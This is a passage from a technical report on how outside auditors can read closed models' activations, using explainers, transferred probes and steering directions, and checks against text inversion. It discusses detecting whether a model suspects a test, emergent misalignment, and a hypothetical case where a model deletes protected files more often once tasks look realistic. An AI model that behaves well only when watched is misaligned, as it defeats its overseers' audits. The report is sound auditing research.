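Shared coordinates cannot account for the hint task, however, because no vectors pass between the models. A simpler explanation is that a copy of Qwen can predict what Qwen would answer without the hint by ignoring the hint and answering the question itself. The copy has the same knowledge as the target and tends to make the same mistakes. Singh and colleagues discuss this kind of self-simulation in connection with an earlier experiment. They accept that it gives a model information about itself that an outsider lacks, but deny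 that it requires the model to represent its own states.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) measured how large the advantage is when everyone works from text alone. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, a model makes a yes-or-no judgement, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains it. Other models then guess what it would decide about a similar patient, with and without the explanation. If $A_0$ is their accuracy without it and $A_1$ their accuracy with it, the score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

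$$\text{NSG} = \frac{A_1 - A_0}{1 - A_0}.$$

An explanation that raises accuracy from 70% to 80%, for instance, provides a third of the possible 30-point gain. The researchers then replaced each explanation with one written by a different family's model that had given the same answer.

| Model family | Own explanation | Explanation by another family |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
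| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

In every family, a model's own explanation was better than one from a different model, even when the other model was stronger. The Gemma models do not write out reasoning before they answer, so access to private written reasoning cannot be the only cause. But explanations from other models still provided around nine-tenths of the benefit, even though those models saw no activations. The explanations concerned ordinary judgements that a model had little reason to misrepresent. Mayne and colleagues leave open whether the results would hold for a model trying to hide its reasons.

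In a survey, Barez, Belinda Li and colleagues conclude that privileged access is possible on some tasks under favourable conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable. Among the evidence against it, they cite a study in which models were no better at predicting their own sampling temperature (a setting that controls how random their output is) than other models'.

### More data or a stronger explainer

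How much of the lost accuracy an auditor can recover depends on which of these explanations is right. If the main obstacle is unfamiliar coordinates, more data should help, particularly activations from the same texts in both models. The gain from fitting the 70B model's map in advance supports this. But the developer would then have to release more activations, and each extra batch increases what could leak.

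A stronger explainer would also help, but only once the connection between the models is good. The 70B model with a randomly initialized map was the largest of the trained explainers but the worst on features. With the adapter and two-stage training of *Universal Activation Verbalizer*, the largest model was the best. An auditor with a fixed budget should therefore probably improve the connection before paying for a bigger model.

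Neither remedy helps much with self-simulation, because a larger model is no more likely to share the target's particular mistakes. But the auditor may not need an explainer for this: to find out what a model would answer without a hint, the auditor can delete the hint and ask again, which is more reliable than either explainer's prediction. Training the explainer to imitate the target's answers might also narrow the accuracy gap, but that is a step towards copying the model, so the developer would have good reason to refuse.

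If models have some real ability to inspect themselves, some information would be available only to an explainer derived from the target, however much data the auditor had, and the developer would have to run that explainer in-house. These studies neither show that such information exists nor rule it out. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* had the best connection between models but tested only questions about the text. Belinda Li and colleagues asked about the target's own processing but used a much simpler connection. Until someone asks about the target's processing using the better connection, nobody can say how much accuracy an auditor would lose on a question such as whether the target suspected a test.

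## Can a tool built on an open model be carried over to a closed one?

An auditor who already knows what to look for may not need an explainer. A probe is enough to check whether a model is lying, for example, and the auditor can build one on an open model, where labelled examples are easy to produce. But that probe works only on the open model's activations. To use it on a developer's model, the auditor needs a map between the two models' activations, which researchers fit by running both models on the same prompts. In tests on open models, some tools transferred this way have worked as well as tools built on the target model itself, while others have failed completely. The choice of prompts seems to explain much of the difference.

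### Fitting the map

Suppose the auditor's open model, the source, produces a vector $x_i$ for prompt $i$, and the target produces $y_i$ for the same prompt. Ridge regression finds the matrix $W$ that minimises

$$\sum_i \lVert (y_i - \bar y) - W(x_i - \bar x) \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert W \rVert^2,$$

where $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ are the two models' average activations. The first term is the error in predicting the target's activations from the source's. The second is a penalty on large numbers in $W$, and $\lambda$ sets how heavy it is. Without the penalty, a matrix with millions of entries could fit a few hundred prompts exactly and still predict badly on new ones.

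Many directions are differences between two averages, such as the average activation on harmful requests minus the average on harmless ones. If $d$ is such a direction in the source model, $Wd$ is the version carried over to the target model. Fitting $W$ needs no labels, since the two activations in a pair only have to come from the same prompt.

### Why two models' activations might correspond

The best-known reason to expect a tool built on an open model to work on a closed one is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. According to this hypothesis, models' representations converge on a shared one as the models become more capable, even if one model learned from text and another from images. If that is right, two language models would represent much the same information in different coordinates.

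The main objection comes from *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026), which shows that common similarity scores rise with model size even when two models share nothing. For some scores, the value expected by chance grows with the length of the vectors relative to the number of samples. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper models are more likely to score high by chance. Gröger and colleagues measured these effects by shuffling the samples, and corrected for them. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correlation between the language model's capability and linear CKA, a measure of overall similarity, fell from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation stayed near 0.85 for a measure of whether both models place the same items close together. They conclude that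 models converge on which items are neighbours, but not on the distances between them.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this comparison changed both the scale and the kind of similarity. The study looked at the shortest network of links that joins all the items and found that more capable models increasingly share those links too. Agreement weakened when the links also had to have similar lengths.

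This dispute matters less to an auditor than it may seem, because an auditor only needs two particular language models to be similar enough. Both studies compare language models with vision or video models and ask whether similarity grows with capability. In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) measured similarity for 136 pairs of language models. Linear CKA averaged 0.84 at middle depth and 0.01 when they shuffled the prompts, so chance explains little of the similarity. They compared layers at fixed depths, which avoids the lucky-match problem. Nonlinear maps predicted the target model's activations only slightly better than linear ones.

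### Three tools and 110 pairs of models

Similar activations don't guarantee that a carried tool will work, so Armstrong and colleagues tested this separately. They used 11 open models from five families, with between 1 billion and 72 billion weights, and carried tools from each model to every other, which makes 110 ordered pairs. They built three tools:

- a refusal direction, from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, which makes a model refuse harmless requests when added to its activations;
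- a correctness direction, from 50 labelled questions, which picks the right answer from several candidates;
- a sentiment probe, from 50 positive and 50 negative reviews.

They scored the first two by recovery, the share of the effect of the target's own tool that the carried one reproduces:

$$R = \frac{E_{\text{carried}} - E_0}{E_{\text{native}} - E_0}.$$

For refusal, $E$ is the share of harmless requests that the target refuses, and $E_0$ is the share it refuses without any tool. For example, if the target refuses 2% without a tool, 82% with its own direction, and 42% with the carried one, recovery is 50%. For correctness, $E$ is accuracy on two question sets, ARC and TruthfulQA. A negative score means the carried tool did worse than the target's ordinary ranking of the answers. For sentiment, the table gives plain accuracy, which was 89.5% for the targets' own probes.

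| Prompts used to fit the map | Refusal | ARC | TruthfulQA | Sentiment accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,400 ordinary questions | 54% | 16% | 77% | 81.7% |
| The same, plus prompts of the kind the tool reads | 102% | 88% | 98% | 89.6% |
| The same, plus similar prompts from other datasets | 88% | 73% | 82% | 88.6% |
| School mathematics only | 2% | −66% | 15% | 57.5% |
| Ordinary questions, carrying a random direction | 0% | −149% | −3% | 47.5% |

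The added prompts had no labels, and a few were enough to carry over the refusal direction. With 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts added to the ordinary questions, the map recovered an average of 102% of the refusal effect. Of 500 runs with different random draws, 97% recovered at least 80% of the effect, and the worst recovered 44%. Random directions recovered at most 1%, so the result doesn't come from just disturbing the target model. In one example, Llama-3.1-70B was asked to name three jobs related to computer programming. It answered normally when given a direction carried from Qwen2.5-7B through the map built from ordinary questions alone, but said it couldn't help when the map also used the added prompts.

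The researchers compared directions at a single strength for each target, so scores above 100% don't mean that a carried direction is better than the original. Over the full range of strengths, recovery was 95%.

The source model's size and family mattered surprisingly little for refusal. Even the smallest Llama steered the 70-billion-weight model at 101%. But on ARC, results from the two smallest sources ranged from −25% to 89%, while every source with at least 2.6 billion weights recovered 86% or more. An auditor's open model will usually be weaker than the closed one, so starting from the largest open model available would be safer for tools that depend on knowledge.

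The averages also hide large differences between targets. Refusal recovery with the map for ordinary questions was 81% for Gemma-2-2B and 12% for Qwen2.5-7B. An auditor examining a closed model would not know in advance which of these it resembled.

### The coverage score

Armstrong and colleagues explain these results by whether the map's training prompts vary in the direction the tool uses. They measure this with a coverage score between 0 and 1,

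$$c = \frac{\lVert (C + \lambda I)^{-1} C\, d \rVert}{\lVert d \rVert}, \qquad C = \sum_i (x_i - \bar x)(x_i - \bar x)^{\top},$$

where $d$ is the tool and $C$ records how much the source's activations vary in each direction.

Imagine a source whose vectors have two numbers, the first for a request's topic and the second for how harmful it is. Ordinary questions cover many topics but are almost all harmless. Say the squared deviations from the average add up to 99 for the first number and 0.25 for the second, and the two numbers are uncorrelated. With $\lambda = 1$, the formula multiplies the first part of the tool by $99/100 = 0.99$ and the second by $0.25/1.25 = 0.2$. A refusal direction of $(0.6, 0.8)$, which has length 1, shrinks to $(0.594, 0.16)$, so

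$$c = \sqrt{0.594^2 + 0.16^2} \approx 0.62.$$

The tool mostly tracked harm, but after passing through the map it mostly tracks topic. Now suppose the auditor adds enough harmful requests to raise the second sum from 0.25 to 19. The second factor becomes $19/20 = 0.95$, and $c$ rises to about 0.96. The carried tool's direction becomes $(0.594, 0.76)$, which is almost exactly right.

Armstrong and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the two models correspond linearly on the relevant prompts, the angle $\theta$ between the expected carried tool and the target's own satisfies

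$$\sin\theta \le \kappa\sqrt{1 - c^2},$$

where $\kappa$ is at least 1 and depends on the pair of models. In more than 16,000 runs, higher coverage went with higher recovery. The correlation was about 0.7 for refusal and for both question sets, but only 0.45 for the sentiment probe. Refusal runs with a score of at least 0.95 recovered 99% on average, and those below 0.8 recovered 4%.

An auditor could easily misjudge the map's coverage by looking at the prompts. The ordinary questions used to fit the map included 600 from ARC, yet recovery on ARC was only 16%. The map was fitted on questions alone, whereas the correctness direction is applied to a question followed by a candidate answer.

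An auditor could calculate most of the score without the developer's help. The score uses the target's activations only to choose $\lambda$, so the auditor could try a range of $\lambda$ values on the open model and improve the prompts before asking the developer to run anything. But a high score shows only that the prompts are adequate. Among pairs of models that used the same map for ordinary questions, coverage did not predict which pairs would transfer refusal well, because $\kappa$ differs from pair to pair.

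Coverage also explains an earlier, discouraging finding by some of the same researchers that maps fitted on one subject fail on others. In the new study, a map fitted on one of nine subjects had an average $R^2$ of 0.48 on new prompts from that subject and −1.94 on the other eight. $R^2$, like the FVE used for natural language autoencoders, is the fraction of variance explained, so a negative value is worse than always guessing the average. A single map fitted on all nine subjects scored 0.47, almost as well as the single-subject maps did on their own subjects. But a map fitted on eight scored −0.62 on the ninth, so even fitting on a varied set of prompts did not make it work on an unfamiliar subject.

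### When random directions worked as well

*Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (Syed, 2026) reports the most direct evidence against carrying tools between models. Syed trained four small models (1 to 3 billion weights) on insecure code. This kind of training can make a model misbehave on unrelated requests too, which is called emergent misalignment. Syed measured one symptom, how many replies to 115 mostly non-coding prompts contained code or references to insecure code. He then computed the difference between each model's average activations before and after the training, and subtracted this direction from its activations as the model ran.

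Each model's own direction reduced the count by 21 to 51 replies. In three of the four models, random directions of the same length did almost nothing. Directions carried from another model reduced the count in six of twelve pairs, by 13 to 46 replies. In all six, however, a random direction of equal length had at least half the effect, so the carried direction changed the model's behaviour in a way that was not clearly specific to the misalignment.

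Several differences could explain why Syed's results differ from those of Armstrong and colleagues. Syed built his maps from 115 prompts, whereas Armstrong and colleagues used thousands. His measure is also easier to change by accident, because a disturbed model may stop writing code, whereas a random disturbance is unlikely to make a model politely refuse harmless requests. And since random directions had little effect in the tests within a model, the directions carried between models were probably longer, and a change that large may disrupt the target model whatever its direction. But Armstrong and colleagues did not rerun Syed's case with a better map, and emergent misalignment is closer to what an auditor would look for than refusal or sentiment is.

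Syed's results for detection are more encouraging. In eleven of twelve pairs, a carried direction distinguished the misaligned model's activations from the original's with 72% to 93% accuracy, against 50% for guessing. Accuracy was only 23% in the remaining pair, Qwen to Gemma. Some of the high scores were also very uncertain. The 93% estimate for Llama to Gemma, for example, had an interval from 8% to 97%. Syed concludes that screening across architectures is feasible but correction is not, and recommends that auditors build probes within the model they are auditing.

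Transfer can be uneven even within a model family. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) took directions that change the language of a model's reply and transferred them from one size of Gemma-2 to another. The transferred directions worked well for some languages and poorly for others, with few in between.

### Reading and steering need different rules

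Part of the trouble may be that researchers have carried two kinds of tool in the same way. A steering direction is something to add to an activation, while a probe turns an activation into a score. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, carry each by its own rule. If $M_{A \to B}$ maps model A's activations to model B's, and $M_{B \to A}$ is a separate map in the other direction, then

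$$\delta_B = M_{A \to B}\,\delta_A \quad \text{(steering)}, \qquad w_B = M_{B \to A}^{\top}\, w_A \quad \text{(probing)}.$$

The reason is clearest when the two models differ only in scale. Suppose B's first number is always ten times A's, and the second numbers are equal. Pushing A by $(1, 1)$ is then equivalent to pushing B by $(10, 1)$. But a probe that adds A's two numbers must multiply B's first number by 0.1 to get the same score, so it becomes $(0.1, 1)$. The steering rule would turn the probe into $(10, 1)$, which gives the first number a hundred times too much weight.

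Sadeghi and Becker tested the rules on truthfulness and sentiment, using Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. For each concept, they carried tools between all six ordered pairs of models, twelve cases in all. Carried probes kept 81% to 91% of the target's own above-chance AUROC, and carried steering directions kept 44% to 93% of the effect. Probes carried into Gemma by the steering rule kept at most 17% of the above-chance AUROC, and one of them did worse than guessing.

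The probes did better than the steering directions in eleven of the twelve cases, but this lead is less secure than it looks. The targets' own probes were nearly perfect, and AUROC changes little near its maximum even when a probe gets noticeably worse. On a scale that corrects for this, probes led in nine cases. By the criteria the researchers had set in advance, nine cases were inconclusive. The maps came from neutral Wikipedia text and predicted activations on the truthfulness and sentiment texts much less accurately, so poor coverage of those kinds of text may account for some of the steering loss.

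Armstrong and colleagues carried all their tools over by the steering rule, including the two that only read activations, and still got good results. Sadeghi and Becker's findings may explain this, since a direction carried this way works about as well as a probe as the target's own difference of averages. That difference worked well in most of Armstrong and colleagues' models but poorly in Gemma-3-12B, with an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.63. An auditor can't tell beforehand how well it will work in a closed model, so the probing rule is the safer choice. Under that rule, the auditor converts the closed model's activations into the open model's coordinates and runs the original probe there, which doesn't require any change to the developer's model.

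### Which layers correspond

Before fitting a map, the auditor has to decide which layers to pair. Armstrong and colleagues matched layers by relative depth, usually halfway through both models for refusal and three-quarters of the way through for the other tools. This was enough for their results, but Qwen2.5-72B's own refusal direction had no effect at the halfway point at any strength they tried, and worked fully at three-quarters. They found this by testing the target model's own direction, which the auditor of a closed model might not be able to do.

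Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, let the data choose. Their method, MATCHA, builds each layer of one model from a weighted mixture of all the layers of the other,

$$\tilde x_\ell = \sum_j \alpha_{\ell j}\, x_j,$$

and then converts the result to the right coordinates. The weights $\alpha_{\ell j}$ depend on the prompt. The researchers trained it on about a thousand conversations for each of 42 ordered pairs of models, with up to 8 billion weights. Early layers mostly matched early layers and late ones late, but each drew on a band of several neighbours. On new prompts, the converted activation was closest to the correct one 81% to 85% of the time, compared with 69% to 76% when they matched relative depth. Restricting the mixture to a single layer made it worse.

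The gain was smaller for an actual tool. A probe for detecting hallucinated answers reached an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.69 on another model's converted activations, compared with 0.65 to 0.66 with relative depth. Neither would be much use for judging a single answer. An auditor who converts a closed model's activations this way also needs them from every layer, which is a lot to request from a developer for a gain of a few hundredths.

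### Models with a different design

Armstrong and colleagues' eleven models are all dense transformers, which use all their weights for every token. Many large models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a few of many sub-networks. None of the experiments described here carried a tool into a mixture-of-experts model. The activations in these models still form a residual stream, so the same maps would fit in principle, but a single linear map might not relate the source model's activations to those of tokens that take different routes.

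There is some evidence for state-space models, which compress everything they have read into a fixed-size summary instead of looking back at each earlier token. Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026), in *Five Architectures, One Shared Space*, compared one such model, Mamba, with four transformers of similar size, all with under 2 billion weights. They fitted linear maps between the final layers, and a converted activation was closest to the right text among 32 candidates in 70% to 97% of cases. The best map was between Mamba and a transformer. The maps were less accurate in the middle layers, where auditors often want to look. A shared space that the researchers built from ordinary prose also did poorly on mathematical notation, finding the right match among ten only 30% of the time. They did not transfer a probe or a steering direction between models, so their work shows that the activations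 correspond but not that a safety tool would still work after being transferred.

### What the auditor would have to ask for

As with an explainer's adapter, the developer of a closed model would have to run the auditor's prompts and release the matching activations, or fit the map itself. The developer might not need to release much data. Armstrong and colleagues' refusal direction recovered 101% with a map fitted on only 512 prompts of the relevant kind, using one vector per prompt. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* used about 900 times as many texts just for the first stage of training its explainer. A developer worried about what paired activations reveal would find 512 vectors easier to accept, although they would answer only one question for the auditor. The map could also be sensitive, since Armstrong and colleagues found that directions carried over to a target model can weaken its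 refusals as well as strengthen them.

An auditor with those activations should first ask whether carrying a tool over is better than building one directly in the target. For refusal, carrying saved no work, because a direction built in the target from the same 32 prompts recovered 97%, and the only labelling required is sorting prompts into harmful and harmless. Carrying helped more when labels were scarce. A sentiment probe carried over using ten unlabelled reviews was nine points more accurate than one built in the target from ten labelled reviews. On ARC, the carried direction was as useful as about 25 labelled questions.

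Carrying a tool over could help most with flaws that nobody can label in the closed model. An auditor can train an open model to deceive or to pursue a hidden objective, then collect activations known to come from a flawed model. The developer can't supply such examples if it doesn't know whether its own model has the flaw. Syed's experiment is the closest test of this, but both models in each of his pairs had received the same harmful training. A flaw that arose on its own in a frontier model might produce quite different activations.

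Even a good tool needs a map that covers the right prompts, and an auditor looking for an unknown flaw doesn't know which prompts those are. It is sensible to include as many subjects as possible, but eight subjects were not enough to predict the ninth. A carried probe also returns a score for every activation, even where the map is poor. The coverage score can warn the auditor of a poor map for an existing tool, but not for a flaw the auditor hasn't thought to build a tool for.

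## Does the explanation describe the developer's model or the auditor's?

An explainer returns a fluent sentence whether or not it is true of the target model. If the explainer receives an activation for "France" and answers "Paris", it may have supplied the capital from its own knowledge. Or it may have recovered the input text and found the answer there, which researchers call text inversion.

Both errors do less harm in self-explanation, because a copy of the target contains roughly the same knowledge, so its own answer will often be true of the target too. When the explainer is built from a different model, the auditor may learn about that model instead of the target.

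### Questions that the text alone can answer

Millicent Li and colleagues tested how much an explainer's success depends on activations. They used the same six kinds of fact as in their cross-family test, such as countries' currencies and athletes' sports, but this time each explainer read its own model's activations. For comparison, an ordinary copy of the model read the input text and the question. Llama averaged 0.64 both as an explainer trained by the LatentQA method and as an ordinary reader. Ministral averaged 0.61 as an explainer and 0.68 as a reader.

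These questions don't require activations, though an explainer might still answer them by reading what the target knows. The researchers therefore tested whether recovered text was enough to answer them. They trained another copy of Llama on 8.8 million web passages to rebuild a text from its activations, then had an ordinary Llama answer the questions from the rebuilt text. The ordinary Llama averaged 0.64 over the six tasks, compared with 0.61 for the explainer that received activations from the same layer. It was much better at naming the country a dish comes from (0.59 against 0.30) and somewhat worse on athletes' sports (0.76 against 0.83). The rebuilt texts were less accurate when they were based on only one token's activation.

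A high score on such questions, including those in *Universal Activation Verbalizer*, therefore shows only that the input can be recovered from the activations, and an auditor who wrote the input already has it.

### When the two models know different things

Millicent Li and colleagues trained the target, a version of Llama, on biographies of people they had invented, to separate its knowledge from the explainer's. The explainer, which had not seen the biographies, then had to report six attributes of each person, such as country of origin and favourite food, from the target's activations.

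In one version of the test, the attributes fitted what the people's names suggested, and the explainer got the country right 72% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the attributes among the people and trained a new target on the result, accuracy fell to 3%. The explainer's answers matched the original, stereotypical attributes better than the shuffled ones that the target had learned, so it had evidently been guessing from the names. In a third version, the people and attributes were fantasy. The explainer scored zero on all six attributes, although the researchers had confirmed that the target had learned them.

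They also reversed the set-up, training the explainer on facts about fantasy people that the target had not been trained on. A faithful explainer would have scored zero. This one averaged 27%, ranging from 12% to 45% depending on the attribute. When both models had been trained on fantasy facts, the average was 24%. Some of the correct answers may have been lucky guesses, since each attribute had at most ten possible values. But even a lucky guess came from the explainer's training, because the target had not been trained on the list of values either.

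The zero scores are harder to interpret. In the experiment where both models knew the facts, a probe trained directly on the target's activations scored only 18% to 38%, so the activations may have contained little for any method to find. The models were also small, with about eight billion weights. Still, the researchers had to deliberately create the mismatch in knowledge between the two models, whereas an auditor with a different model would face one from the start. The mismatch would be greatest for facts from the developer's private training data, which an auditor may particularly want to uncover.

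### Evidence that explainers do read the target

The ablations in *Universal Activation Verbalizer* remove or replace parts of the system to address the simpler worry that an explainer ignores the activations. Without any activation, the untrained Qwen explainer did poorly, especially on facts. Giving it the output of an untrained adapter did not help, and an adapter trained only to reconstruct text helped a little. The researchers also trained a control version on activations paired at random with the wrong answers. The full system, with the right activations, did best on facts and gist.

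The exception was classification, where the trained explainer apparently answered some questions from their wording alone. This should worry an auditor, because "Does the model think this is a test?" is a classification question. These ablations also can't show whether an explainer reads the target's conclusions or recovers the text and draws its own.

In *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence against text inversion. They used three copies of each of four open models, fine-tuned for the Taboo game with a different secret word for each copy ("moon", "ship" or "snow"). They read the copies' activations with the natural language autoencoders that Anthropic's researchers had released for the original models, without training the autoencoders further. Four of the prompts asked for the secret and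 contained none of the three words, so the three copies of a model processed identical text up to the start of their replies. In that shared text, the descriptions named the copy's own secret word at 12% to 25% of positions, and another copy's word at no more than 2.8%.

Text inversion would have given the same answer for all three copies, and so would the explainer's own knowledge, because the explainer was the same each time. The difference in answers must therefore have come from the activations.

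This result may not carry over to an outside audit, for two reasons. The explainers began as copies of the original models, so the experiment did not test an explainer from another family. The secret words were also ordinary English words in any explainer's vocabulary, which may be why the method worked here when explainers failed on the fantasy people. An explainer may be able to identify a familiar concept that is active in the target but be unable to express a fact it has never learned. If so, an auditor's explainer would have a better chance of detecting the target's suspicion that it is being tested than of naming an unpublished document in the target's training data.

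Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, removed the text's influence more directly. They ran a fine-tuned model and its original on the same prompt and described only the difference,

$$\Delta = h^{\text{tuned}} - h^{\text{original}}.$$

Whatever the text contributes equally to both activations cancels out. In tests on 20 secret-word copies of each of four models, the method recovered the word for most copies. The most informative positions came before the user's message, so the fine-tuned model did not have to write anything. The method did less well at detecting emergent misalignment, where it beat a black-box baseline but not the best methods for comparing two models.

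The same researchers also had the explainer describe vectors that no text had produced, which they made by adding and subtracting activations, as in "king" minus "man" plus "woman". At the most informative position, the descriptions included the expected word ("queen" in this example) 80% to 87% of the time and almost never included the subtracted one. Descriptions that included neither of the added words contained the expected word even more often, so the explainer probably did not recover the added words and infer the answer from them.

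### A benchmark designed around the problem

Bauer and colleagues built AObench to test activation oracles on tasks where recovering the text should help less. One task asks why a model is about to backtrack in its reasoning. The original oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 with only the last activation and 2.10 with the last 50. The target model itself scored below 2.10 when it answered the same question from the full text, so the activations seem to have added something that the text did not make obvious.

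AObench also measures two common faults, vagueness and hallucination (inventing specific but unsupported details). The improved training recipe raised the score for avoiding hallucination from 68.8% to 84.6%. The specificity score rose from 0.076 to 0.205, where zero is chance. Much of the later improvement in avoiding hallucination came from inserting the activation at greater strength, which an auditor could easily try. Bauer and colleagues warn that language models' grades for open-ended answers are noisy and that some scores depend on how the question is phrased.

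They also found that oracles built on Qwen often answer "No" regardless of the question. On a test for sycophancy, the original oracle was right only 50% of the time, but the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No" separated the cases well, with an AUROC of 0.83. An auditor should record those probabilities, because a plain "No" to "Does the model suspect a test?" may reflect only the oracle's bias toward that answer.

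### Themes, details and repetition

Natural language autoencoders also confabulate, even though they receive no question that could prompt them towards an answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract checkable claims from descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6's activations and compare them with the input text. Claims about the theme were true more often than claims about particular names or quotations. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* gives the figures as 64% for themes, 28% for named entities and 24% for details. Most false claims were still related to the text's subject.

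Claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read descriptions for themes and give more weight to repeated claims. They also tried using the reconstructor to detect false claims. Deleting a true claim from a description usually made the rebuilt activation worse than deleting a false one did, but the effect was too noisy to judge individual claims. These findings all concern claims about the input, which anyone can check. It is unknown whether they hold for claims about what the model was computing.

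A good reconstruction score does not show that the descriptions are true. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes an experiment on Qwen2.5-7B in which Claude wrote deliberately false descriptions for the first stage of training. The finished autoencoder explained 68% of the variance in the activations, compared with 70% for one trained normally, although 99.3% of its claims were implausible. Even for the normally trained one, only 7.6% of claims were plausible by the end of training, down from 21% before reinforcement learning. One likely reason reconstruction stays good is that the final paragraph of each description quotes the last token, which provides most of the information needed. An autoencoder trained on that paragraph alone explained 67% of the variance.

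Training did remove irrelevant material. When the researchers added a sentence to every initial description saying that Carthage must be destroyed, the sentence disappeared within the first 12% of reinforcement learning. The experiment used a small model and a fifth of the usual documents, and the autoencoder for Opus 4.6 was far more truthful. But an auditor who trained an explainer this way would still have to check its claims separately, even if it reconstructed the activations well.

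Sampling several answers takes little compute and can catch made-up answers. Bauer and colleagues asked an oracle for a secret word ten times and kept the answer only if at least eight samples agreed. Accuracy rose from 46.6% to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of the cases passed the filter. This method works against random errors but would not catch an explainer that consistently supplies "Paris" from its own knowledge, because all ten samples would agree.

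Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, used text inversion as the explanation method. One model rebuilds the source text from an activation without seeing any question, and a separate model answers questions from the rebuilt text alone. Anyone can read the rebuilt text to see which step introduced an error. The researchers sampled eight reconstructions of each text, scored them on gist, details, and names and numbers, and trained the first model to prefer the better ones. With Llama-3.1-8B as the target, a Qwen3-4B explainer scored 0.624, compared with 0.608 for Llama explaining its own activations by the same method and 0.492 for the best earlier explainer. On clinical summaries, the method invented patient names far less often than earlier explainers did. However, 37% of Qwen's reconstructions were highly repetitive.

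This improves the part of the job that matters least to the auditor, who usually has the text. It could still serve as a baseline. Anything in an explainer's answer that the rebuilt text doesn't support came from either the target's processing or the explainer's own knowledge, and the auditor can concentrate on finding out which.

### Checks for an outside auditor

These experiments suggest several checks an auditor could run on an explanation. The last column of the table lists what each check would need beyond the explainer and the activations already released.

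| Check | What the result would suggest | Further access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold the activation | If the answer stays the same, it came from the question | None |
| Give the explainer the text instead | If it does equally well, text inversion could explain its success | None, if the auditor wrote the prompts |
| Swap in an activation from another input | If the answer stays the same, it does not depend on this input | None |
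| Swap in an activation from another model on the same text | If the answer changes, it reflects more than the text | Activations from a second version of the developer's model, or an open model with its own adapter |
| Use a second explainer from another family | If the two disagree, at least one is wrong | The original training activations, to fit a second adapter |
| Turn the description into a prediction and test it | If the behaviour does not change as predicted, the description is false or unimportant | Ordinary queries |
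| Change the activation during a run | If the behaviour changes as predicted, the target uses the information | Permission to edit activations |

Swapping models is the most useful check on text inversion, but it is easy to get wrong. An open model from another family needs its own adapter, so a changed answer might reflect the adapter. Two versions of the developer's model could share one adapter, so comparing them is cleaner. Blasi Núñez and colleagues found that an autoencoder still reconstructed the activations of lightly fine-tuned copies well, and that reconstruction was noticeably worse only for the largest model. If the answer doesn't change, the explanation may still be right, because both versions may represent the same thing.

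Millicent Li and colleagues suggest a related test. The auditor would ask the developer's model and the explainer's original model the same questions, and keep those that they answer differently. If the explainer switches from its own answer to that of the developer's model when given that model's activations, it is probably reading them. The test needs only queries and activations for the chosen inputs, and disagreements are easier to find when the explainer comes from a different model family.

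Agreement between two explainers is weaker evidence than it seems, because models from different families have read much of the same public text and both would supply "Paris" from it. Agreement with a different kind of tool is stronger evidence. When Opus 4.6 reported the correct sum, 491, although a rigged calculator had returned 492, the autoencoder's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer in advance. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then traced which internal features had influenced the answer and reached the same conclusion. An outsider would need much deeper access to trace those features.

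Running every check multiplies the number of explanations, so it helps to choose carefully which tokens to explain. Torrielli and colleagues ranked tokens by their place in the chat format, such as whether they fell in the user's message or the reply. On three of their four datasets, explaining the top 5% of tokens produced a relevant description in nearly as many transcripts as explaining every token.

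### A worked example

In a hypothetical case, an auditor has activations from 200 staged coding tasks in which a model could delete protected files, and asks the explainer whether the model regards each task as a test.

| What the explainer receives | Answers "yes" |
|---|---|
| The model's activations on the staged tasks | 62% |
| No activation | 9% |
| Activations from ordinary coding requests | 12% |
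| The text of the staged tasks | 60% |
| An earlier version's activations on the staged tasks | 28% |

The second and third rows show that the answer depends on the activations from these tasks. But the fourth row shows that the explainer also labels the tasks suspicious when given their text directly. If the auditor had stopped there, the 62% could have reflected the explainer's own assessment of text it had recovered.

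The last row makes that less likely, because the rate is 34 points lower than in the first row even though the text and the explainer are the same. A poorer fit between the adapter and the earlier version is probably not the cause. When the auditor also asks which programming language each task uses, the explainer is right 91% of the time for the current version and 90% for the earlier one.

The auditor then turns the explanation into a prediction. If the model behaves well because it suspects a test, making the tasks more realistic should increase deletions mainly where the explainer answered "yes". In 400 runs on those tasks, the model deletes files in 1% before the rewriting and 6% after it. The standard error of that difference is

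$$\sqrt{\frac{0.01 \times 0.99}{400} + \frac{0.06 \times 0.94}{400}} \approx 0.013,$$

or 1.3 percentage points, so the five-point rise is unlikely to be chance. On the tasks where the explainer answered "no", the rate goes from 5% to 6%. The rewriting may have changed more than the signs of a test, but it did so for both groups, and only the group that the explainer had picked out changed much. The auditor now has reasonable evidence about the developer's model, and the behavioural part of it required only queries.

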